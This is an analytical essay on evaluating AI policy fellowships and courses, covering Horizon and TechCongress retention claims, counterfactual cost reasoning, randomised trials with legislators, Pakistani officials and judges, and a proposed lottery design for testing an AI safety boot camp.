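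The Presidential Innovation Fellows, a federal programme that brings technologists into agencies, had a higher rate than TechCongress. Its acting director told FedScoop that agencies had directly hired about 46 of its 122 fellows, or 38 percent. Sarah Schacht reviewed this programme and two similar ones and found that such programmes needed to do more to keep people in government after the fellowship, according to FEDmanager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes*. The higher rate doesn't prove that the federal programme is better than TechCongress, because agencies and congressional offices have different budgets and different jobs to offer.

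### Horizon's retention claims

Horizon reports how many fellows stay in policy. This measure is broader than conversion because it includes jobs outside the host office and outside government. The figure has varied with the date and with what Horizon counts.

| Date | Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Probably before January 2025 | 100% | Fellows who had finished and stayed in policy and public service roles |
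| Summer 2025 | More than 90% | Alumni who moved into full-time roles in policy and government |
| Summer 2025 | 100% | Alumni who moved into policy, public service or graduate programmes |
| January 2026 | "A large majority" | Alumni who stay in policy and public service careers |
| July 2026 | Over 90% | Alumni who moved into full-time roles in policy and government |

The first claim comes from a recommendation by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, which calls Antony Blinken the Secretary of State. The others come from Horizon's advertisements for fellows and staff, which other organisations reposted. *2026 Horizon Fellowship* contains both claims from summer 2025, which are consistent with each other if up to a tenth of the alumni had gone to graduate school.

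The evidence doesn't support reading the table as a steady decline. The vague phrase appeared in a job notice from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and six months later the figure was again over 90 percent in the call that Binghamton University reproduced. Any change probably came between the first claim and the second, when some early fellows may have gone to graduate school.

The July 2026 figure also doesn't show how many fellows stayed in policy. It would include a fellow who joined a think tank after her placement and left a year later for a job in software sales. "Policy" needs a definition too. It certainly includes think tanks, and it might include the policy team of an AI company, which many donors would not regard as public service. Horizon could answer most of these questions by publishing a table of where each cohort was working one, two and three years after the fellowship.

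Founders Pledge also interviewed several current and former Horizon fellows and several other people in American policy circles. All of them praised Horizon's ability to find good placements. The fellows all said that Horizon had meaningfully influenced their decision to enter public service and that they planned to continue in it. By then the programme had placed more than 50 fellows.

Those interviews directly address what the fellows would have done without Horizon. But Founders Pledge interviewed only "several" fellows and doesn't explain how it chose them. People who have just received a salary, training and introductions from an organisation are also likely to give it credit. Founders Pledge itself judged it too early to evaluate the effect on careers with confidence. It still recommended Horizon as one of the best bets for supporting new talent in the field. That is a reasonable way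 to make a grant under uncertainty, but the recommendation shouldn't count as evidence that the programme works.

### What the fellows would have done anyway

Horizon and TechCongress choose people who want to work in policy and are likely to be good at it, and many of them would have found policy jobs without a fellowship. Because of this selection effect, fellows would differ from the general population even if the programmes did nothing for them.

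Suppose 90 of 100 fellows are still working in policy two years after the programme, compared with 60 of 100 applicants who reached the last round but did not get a place. If the fellows would have worked in policy at the same rate as those applicants without the programme, it added 30 people to the field, and the other 60 fellows would have been there anyway.

The programme costs $15 million at roughly $150,000 per fellow, which is what one full Horizon fellow costs for a year. That is about $167,000 for each of the 90 people retained, but $500,000 for each of the 30 additional people. If 80 of the near-misses had gone into policy, only ten fellows would count as additional, at $1.5 million each, although the retention rate would still be 90 percent.

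This calculation undervalues the programme in one respect, because it assigns no value to the fellowship year itself. If each fellow's work was worth $100,000 to the host office, the net cost would fall by $10 million, back to about $167,000 per additional person. However, nobody knows what that work was worth.

The 30-point difference is probably closer to a maximum than to a best guess, because the fellows may differ from the applicants who just missed. Interviewers look for commitment to public service, and if they can spot it, the fellows would have gone into policy more often than the near-misses even without the programme. Suppose 75 of the 100 fellows would have gone into policy anyway. The programme then added only 15 people, at $1 million each.

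Comparing fellows with near-misses can also understate how useful fellowships are as a group, because near-misses may join a different fellowship instead. If 20 of the 60 near-misses got into policy only because AAAS or TechCongress took them, then closing this programme would mean 30 fewer people in policy, but closing all the fellowships would mean a larger loss.

### A real comparison with finalists

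*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) made this sort of comparison with real people, following 2,141 fellows and finalists from 17 cohorts of four American fellowships. The programmes, none of which was about AI, were Foster America, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and the Presidential Management Fellows Program, a federal scheme for recruiting future leaders.

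The researchers took job histories from public professional profiles, covering the ten years before each person applied and up to nine years afterwards. They compared how government employment changed in the two groups. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the share of fellows in government rises from 20 to 70 percent and the share of finalists from 15 to 35. The fellows gain 50 points and the finalists 20, so the estimated effect is 30 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any gap that already existed between the groups and would have stayed the same without the fellowship.

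Fellows were an estimated 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job in the year right after the fellowship, the same figure, by coincidence, as in the invented example of the near-misses. The gap shrank later but was still there eight years after the fellowship began, six or seven years after a typical one- or two-year term ended. Fellows were not noticeably more likely than finalists to have a job of any kind or to be in graduate school, so the difference was in where they worked.

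This is much better evidence than a retention rate, but 57 percent of the finalists also worked in government at some point in the following years. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that fellowships were bringing in talented people who would not otherwise have gone into the public sector and helping them stay. The 57 percent suggests that, without a fellowship, only some fellows would never have entered government, while others would have entered later or left sooner. It can't be compared directly with the 30 points, because it covers several years and the 30 points cover one.

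The choice of finalists is the study's main weakness. Linos and colleagues counted people as finalists if they reached the last stage but, depending on the programme, either received no offer or did not find a placement. According to Roll Call's *Staffers Left Behind* (2014), only 215 of the 668 Presidential Management Fellows finalists from 2013 had found an appointment by late February 2014. One finalist met almost 100 people, including 35 at the State Department, before he gave up and joined an international development organisation.

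Some of the finalists who missed out surely did so because of bad luck or tight agency budgets. If some interviewed badly, though, they would also have struggled to get other government jobs, and the study's estimate of the fellowship's effect would include that difference. Ten years of job history can't correct for this, because many of these people had never tried to get a government job before. Months of fruitless meetings may also have put some finalists off working in government, in which case part of the gap reflects harm to them rather than help to the fellows.

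The result might not carry over to AI fellowships. Fellows in the four programmes worked in government posts, and some agencies could hire them directly at the end, avoiding a federal hiring process that takes 98 days on average. A Horizon fellow at a think tank doesn't have that advantage. Unsuccessful finalists in the study were also 12 percentage points more likely than fellows to work in education or academia, whereas an AI specialist who misses out on a fellowship may well go to an AI company for far more money. This could make an AI fellowship more valuable, since fewer unsuccessful finalists would end up in government, or it could lead more of its own fellows to leave.

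Sciepura and colleagues published the study's results in an academic journal in 2025. The People Lab, the Harvard group that carried out the study, would like future research to establish why the effect occurs. If the main cause is direct hiring, the government could make hiring faster instead of running a fellowship, but that would not be enough if the effect comes from the experience of the work or the friends that fellows make. This question will be harder to answer for new federal recruits because the Trump administration has ended the Presidential Management Fellows Program.

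AAAS may already have the records for a better comparison. Its selection committees score and rank semi-finalists after their interviews. Candidates just above and just below the cutoff for finalists will often be almost equally good, and which of them gets through may depend on one committee member's mood. Researchers could compare the later careers of these two groups over many years. AAAS has had more than 4,000 fellows since 1973, so the sample should be large enough. Horizon would need to combine several cohorts, but it could look up the applicants it narrowly rejected now, in a week or two, and publish the result next to its retention rate.

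### From careers to better policy

According to Horizon's job notice, the core goal of its fellowship and its career programme is to maximise "the number of career transitions into technology policy work". Retention is the right figure to collect for that goal, provided the organisers subtract the people who would have made the move anyway. But retention doesn't fit any of the four levels, because someone can stay in a policy job for ten years without learning anything new or improving any rules.

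A fellow who is hired by a congressional office may also take a job that would have gone to somebody else. If a senator has money for one technology adviser, hiring the fellow means rejecting another applicant, who might have been nearly as good. The office benefits only to the extent that the fellow is better than that applicant. The benefit is larger when the fellow persuades the senator to create a new post, which is what TechCongress wants.

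People will also disagree about whether some of the results are good. A critic who thinks that Horizon's fellows exaggerate catastrophic risk would see a high retention rate as bad. An engineer who returns to industry counts as a loss in the conversion figures, but TechCongress also aims to produce leaders who can work in both technology and government. She might do more good by explaining to her company why a committee wants certain information than by spending another year as an aide.

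Claims about legislation are the hardest to assess. TechCongress lists $7 billion for internet access among the achievements of Houed, who worked for Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, during the pandemic. She plausibly contributed, but such a relief bill had many authors, and the claim doesn't show what would have been different without her. Allison Jia's account of the Senate procurement bill is more convincing because it concerns a much smaller change, to a definition that her colleagues revised after she objected to it.

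An evaluator could check a case like Jia's by comparing the drafts from before and after her objection and asking another staffer whether anyone else had raised the same point. Checking twenty such cases, chosen at random from fellows' work rather than from their list of successes, would be a good start on measuring effects on policy.

TechCongress's hope that offices will create permanent technology posts is even easier to test. When a converted fellow leaves, the office can hire another technologist, give the subject to a generalist or drop it. Once enough of the converted fellows have left, staff directories would show which of these happened after most of the 35 conversions.

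## Experiments on informing and teaching policymakers

Even a careful comparison of fellows with finalists who weren't selected leaves some doubt about whether the fellows were better candidates from the start. An experiment removes most of that doubt by choosing at random who gets the training. Few researchers have run such experiments with policymakers, and some of the best ones taught subjects other than AI.

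### Emails about AI to state legislators

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff of Purdue University worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some included a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others included neutral facts and a fact sheet. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website.

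The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links and registrations for or attendance at a webinar for legislators that December. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports that expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control group and stories raised it by 34 percent, and concludes that the two worked equally well. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) puts the figure for stories at 30 percent. These are relative increases, so 34 percent could mean a rise from 3 to 4 percent of offices or from 30 to 40 percent.

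The experiment measured engagement but not what anyone knew before or after, so it can't show whether legislators learned anything. A legislator may have closed the fact sheet after ten seconds and remembered nothing, and in many offices an aide probably clicked the link. Someone who read the whole story about Williams would know that facial recognition had led to one wrongful arrest, but not how often it makes mistakes, which a legislator would need to know to write a sensible rule.

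The experiment is more useful for recruiting people to a course. Legislatures with more staff and money engaged much more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. An open invitation would attract some of the people who need a course but tend to miss the legislatures with the fewest staff.

Messages about ethics did as well as messages about economic competition, regardless of party. That may have changed since 2021. In *How new issues become polarized*, Schiff notes that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan, and uses a survey of 129 state legislators to study how a new issue becomes partisan.

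### Matching researchers with congressional offices

Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested a programme much closer to the daily work of Congress. Ninety-six congressional offices agreed in 2019 to take part in a trial on child and family policy. Half received only publicly available research material. For the other half, a policy associate asked each office what it was working on, and the organisers arranged meetings with researchers who knew the subject. These offices could then request a fact sheet, a briefing, testimony or comments on a draft bill.

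About six months after the first survey, staff in the programme valued research as a way of understanding an issue 7 percent more than control staff did (p = 0.04). The two groups did not differ detectably in how much they valued it for making a specific decision, or for defending or attacking an existing proposal. The 7 percent difference is fairly weak evidence of an effect, because if the programme had no effect and the three measures were independent, at least one would pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold about 14 percent of the time.

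The team also read the bills that the offices introduced in the first six months. Of 405 bills on children and families, 108 contained research language, such as a reference to a study or a call for one. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the programme's offices than control offices introduced such a bill, but give no margin of error. The published percentages fit a sample of 92 offices, or about 46 in each group. If the figure means percentage points, the true difference is between 4 and 43 points by a rough calculation. If it means a share 23.3 percent higher than the control group's, the gap is only about 14 points and could be due to chance.

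Research language in a bill is also an imperfect sign that anybody learned something. A bill counted even if it only asked for a study, and researchers could suggest wording, so some of them may have written the relevant sentences themselves. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023) argues that the quality of research terms in a bill matters as well as their presence.

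The programme resembles a fellowship more than a boot camp, because it helped offices with work they were already doing. The control offices had research to read, so the trial gives some evidence that meeting an expert adds something that documents alone don't. This may not hold for superintelligence, though, because experts on childcare can draw on studies of children who have since grown up, and no equivalent studies of superintelligence exist.

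### Teaching econometrics to Pakistani officials

The strongest evidence that officials can learn from a course comes from Pakistan. For *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) taught newly recruited civil servants ("deputy ministers" in the paper) causal inference, the methods researchers use to work out whether a policy caused a result. About 200 of the 15,000 people who sit the exam each year get these posts, and the researchers had access to almost all of one year's intake.

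Each official chose a high or low chance of receiving *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to causal inference, instead of *Mindsight*, a self-help book that served as the placebo. A lottery then decided which book each official received. Because the choice showed who already wanted to learn econometrics, the researchers could separate the effect of the course from the effect of that interest.

Officials in both groups then watched lectures by their book's author, wrote one essay summarising every chapter and another on how they would use the material, and discussed the material online. The best essays won vouchers. The workshop counted for 5 percent of the requirements for graduating from the training academy, which helped determine the officials' postings.

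Four to six months later, the econometrics group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher on the academy's regular exams in research methods and public policy. That gain would move an average official to between the 69th and 79th percentiles of the control group. With about 200 people, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 0.3, so this result is much more reliable than the one from Congress. The researchers didn't set these exams, so officials were less likely to be giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

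Mehmood and colleagues also asked the officials to choose between deworming children and building computer laboratories in schools. The officials then read a summary of a randomised trial on the long-run benefits of deworming and chose again. Among those who had studied econometrics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent. Only officials who had previously underestimated the benefits switched, as would be expected if the evidence had changed their minds. The researchers had suggested the computer laboratories, so officials who wanted to please them would have chosen the laboratories.

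The placebo group didn't respond to the trial, and some of its members moved their beliefs in the wrong direction. This is a little surprising, because Mehmood and colleagues cite Hjort and colleagues (2021), who worked with Brazilian mayors, as evidence that policymakers want causal evidence and respond to it. Officials may respond readily to a finding that is easy to act on, but need training to judge whether a study is any good.

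The Pakistani result warrants caution. The registry entry, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), dates from December 2022, more than a year after the working paper, so it isn't evidence that the researchers chose their measures in advance. The estimated rise in how much officials valued quantitative evidence also changed between versions, from about one standard deviation in the 2021 paper to 1.32 in a conference abstract, *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, 2022).

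### Randomised workshops on AI

The same researchers also ran the trial that comes closest to testing an AI course. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned elite Pakistani bureaucrats to AI workshops. The workshops changed officials' attitudes to adopting AI and their funding for digital projects, and citizens rated the trained officials' effort more highly, particularly on land disputes. The researchers separately randomised officials into what they call "AI fairness activism", which reduced their willingness to adopt AI, their digital funding and their ratings. The abstract doesn't give effect sizes.

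This trial probably grew out of *Training Policymakers in AI*, a plan that Chen, Mehmood and Naseer registered in October 2021. They intended to divide 300 deputy ministers into three equal groups. One would learn about the benefits of AI for policymaking, another would learn about its dangers, and the third would receive no training. The main outcomes were how beneficial officials thought AI was and what policies they chose. The plan didn't include a test of knowledge.

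The results suggest that officials become more enthusiastic about AI after hearing about its benefits and warier after hearing about its problems. Participants in a course on severe risk are therefore likely to leave more worried, whether or not the worry is justified. A change in their views shows that the course is persuasive but is not proof that they learned from it.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, July 2026) reports a newer trial of training in how to use an AI tool, involving 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. One group received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training designed for it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a control group took only the general course. Judges with the specific training used the assistant four times as much as those who received it with the general course. They also used it more for tasks such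 as improving text and less for open-ended legal questions, where made-up answers are harder to catch.

Courts with more of these specially trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 6.3 percent, or 1,848 cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The estimate combines the effects of the assistant and the training, so it doesn't show how many of the extra cases were due to the training. But both groups of judges had the assistant, so the comparison of how they used it is direct evidence about training. That evidence supports the kind of practical instruction governments already give their staff.

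Other recent work does not establish the effect of courses. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports a randomised trial of AI tools for public servants and lists the lack of structured training among the problems that arose. De Silva (2026) registered a trial in Sri Lanka, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, to test whether an AI platform helps officials use evidence. Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma (2026) registered an experiment, *AI at the World Bank*, on how policymakers engage with evidence about AI's effect on productivity.

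*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) examines a course for public servants in Brazil's Federal District, but it relies on two cases in which productivity rose alongside the training, which doesn't establish that the training caused the rise. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports a survey in which 75 percent of public sector workers who used generative AI were optimistic about it in their field, compared with under 40 percent of those who didn't. Using it may have made people more optimistic, but optimists may also be more likely to try it. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned officials to a course on severe AI risk.

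### How far the results carry over

Citing the econometrics trial in favour of an AI safety course assumes that participants would work as hard as the Pakistani officials did. Those officials had passed a very competitive exam, and their course was compulsory, graded and relevant to their next posting. Congressional aides at a boot camp write no essays and return to work within the week. BlueDot's 40-hour course requires more effort, but an official who falls behind usually loses only a certificate. Gains from either programme would probably be smaller than in Pakistan.

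The subject would also need answers that an examiner can mark. A teacher can explain to an official why it is a mistake to treat a correlation as proof of cause. But if an official puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10 percent, experts disagree too widely for an examiner to mark that estimate as too high or too low. Much of an AI safety course, however, covers matters of fact, such as how a developer tests a model, what specification gaming is and what a particular evaluation found. The econometrics result applies fairly well to these.

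These findings carry over less well to decisions about AI. The officials who switched to deworming had just read a trial that bore directly on their choice. No such trial can exist for superintelligence, so an official deciding whether to license advanced models must rely on tests of current models, past incidents and arguments. Training in causal inference might make her worse at this. After their training, the Pakistani officials were willing to pay only half as much for correlational studies, and an official who has learned to distrust everything short of a randomised trial could dismiss a danger because nobody has run one. An AI course would have to teach when it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

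Finally, a change in policy would have to be an improvement. Researchers have argued for years about how much deworming helps, but they can follow treated children and measure their earnings as adults. When fairness activism led Pakistani officials to spend less on digitisation, whether that was good depended on which projects they cut. A law that delays an advanced model is harder to judge, because if no catastrophe follows, nobody will know whether the law prevented one.

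### What an AI course could be tested on

An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by asking questions whose answers people would agree on even if they disagree about severe risk. Factual knowledge is the easiest to test this way. Participants could explain what a system card is, say which agency can require a test, or work out how often a model should succeed at a task of the length METR reports for it.

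People are well calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right. To measure this, a course could ask participants for the probabilities of events that will be settled within a few months, such as whether a bill will leave committee or whether a model will pass a given score on a benchmark. The Brier score for each forecast is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower is better. If a participant gives ten events a 90 percent chance and seven happen, her average score is 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50 percent every time. Answering 70 percent each time would have scored 0.21. Good short-term forecasts don't prove that she is right about the end of the century, but a course does harm if it makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

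The quality of a policymaker's questions matters most for her job. After the course, she could read a system card from which the evaluator has removed an important test, then question an actor playing the company's representative for ten minutes. Two experts, ideally one who worries about severe risk and one who doesn't, would mark the transcript without knowing whether she had taken the course. They would give her credit for asking about the missing test. This costs more than a quiz, but it is close to what happens in an office.

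The evaluator should also record how worried participants are about severe risk, without counting a change in either direction as success. If worry rises a lot while knowledge hardly changes, the course is acting as advocacy, whatever its organisers intend. The evaluator could also usefully ask each participant to write the best case for a view they reject, then ask people who hold that view whether they recognise it as their own.

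### A lottery for places

When a course has more suitable applicants than places, its organisers can run an experiment at little extra cost. Stanford's boot camp would be a good candidate, since it has only about two dozen places and repeats every summer. The organisers would first remove ineligible applicants, then sort the rest by party and chamber and draw lots within each group to preserve the mix they want. They could reserve a few places for people they feel they must invite, as long as they left those people out of the comparison.

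Everyone in the lottery would take a short test before the draw, another soon after the course and a third six months later. Applicants who miss out have little reason to keep taking the tests, so Stanford could offer them its online course for public servants after the last one. The analysis must compare everyone who won a place with everyone who didn't, even if some winners don't attend. Otherwise the busiest aides would drop out of only one group, and the selection effect would return.

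The main difficulty is sample size. The table shows the smallest difference in test scores that a trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting at the 5 percent significance level.

| Winners | Applicants who miss out | Detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 48 | 0.70 |
| 72 (three summers) | 144 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.28 |

An evaluation of one boot camp could detect only an effect near the top of the range found in Pakistan, which is a large effect to expect from three days of lectures. Combining three summers would make it possible to detect an effect about half that size. The test before the draw would help because the evaluator can adjust for what people already knew. If scores before and after the course have a correlation of 0.7, the smallest detectable effect shrinks by almost 30 percent. Sample size would be less of a problem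 for larger online courses, but they would need to recruit enough serving officials.

Organisers who don't want to turn anyone away for the sake of research could use a lottery to decide when each applicant takes the course. Anna Williamson described a trial of this kind, covering six health policy agencies in Sydney, at a 2015 conference (*Proceedings of the 3rd Biennial Conference of the Society for Implementation Research*). It used a stepped wedge design, in which every group eventually gets the programme, in random order. This design suits a course that runs every few months, although the comparison ends as soon as the second group starts.

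Trained aides may also pass on what they learn. In another field experiment, Adam Zelizer briefed about 75 state legislators on real bills. According to the Niskanen Center's summary of its discussion with him, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. If aides who attended the boot camp explain system cards to aides who didn't, the two groups' scores will move closer together and the trial will understate the benefit. Accepting only one applicant per office into the lottery would reduce this problem, though aides in different offices also talk to each other.

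Evaluators could also use a lottery to compare two versions of the same course. Half the participants might spend an hour on recursive self-improvement while the other half listen to the panel of investors. Everyone would still get a place and a certificate. With only 12 people in each group, a general test would almost certainly miss the effect of one hour, so the evaluators would have to ask about the specific facts covered in that hour.
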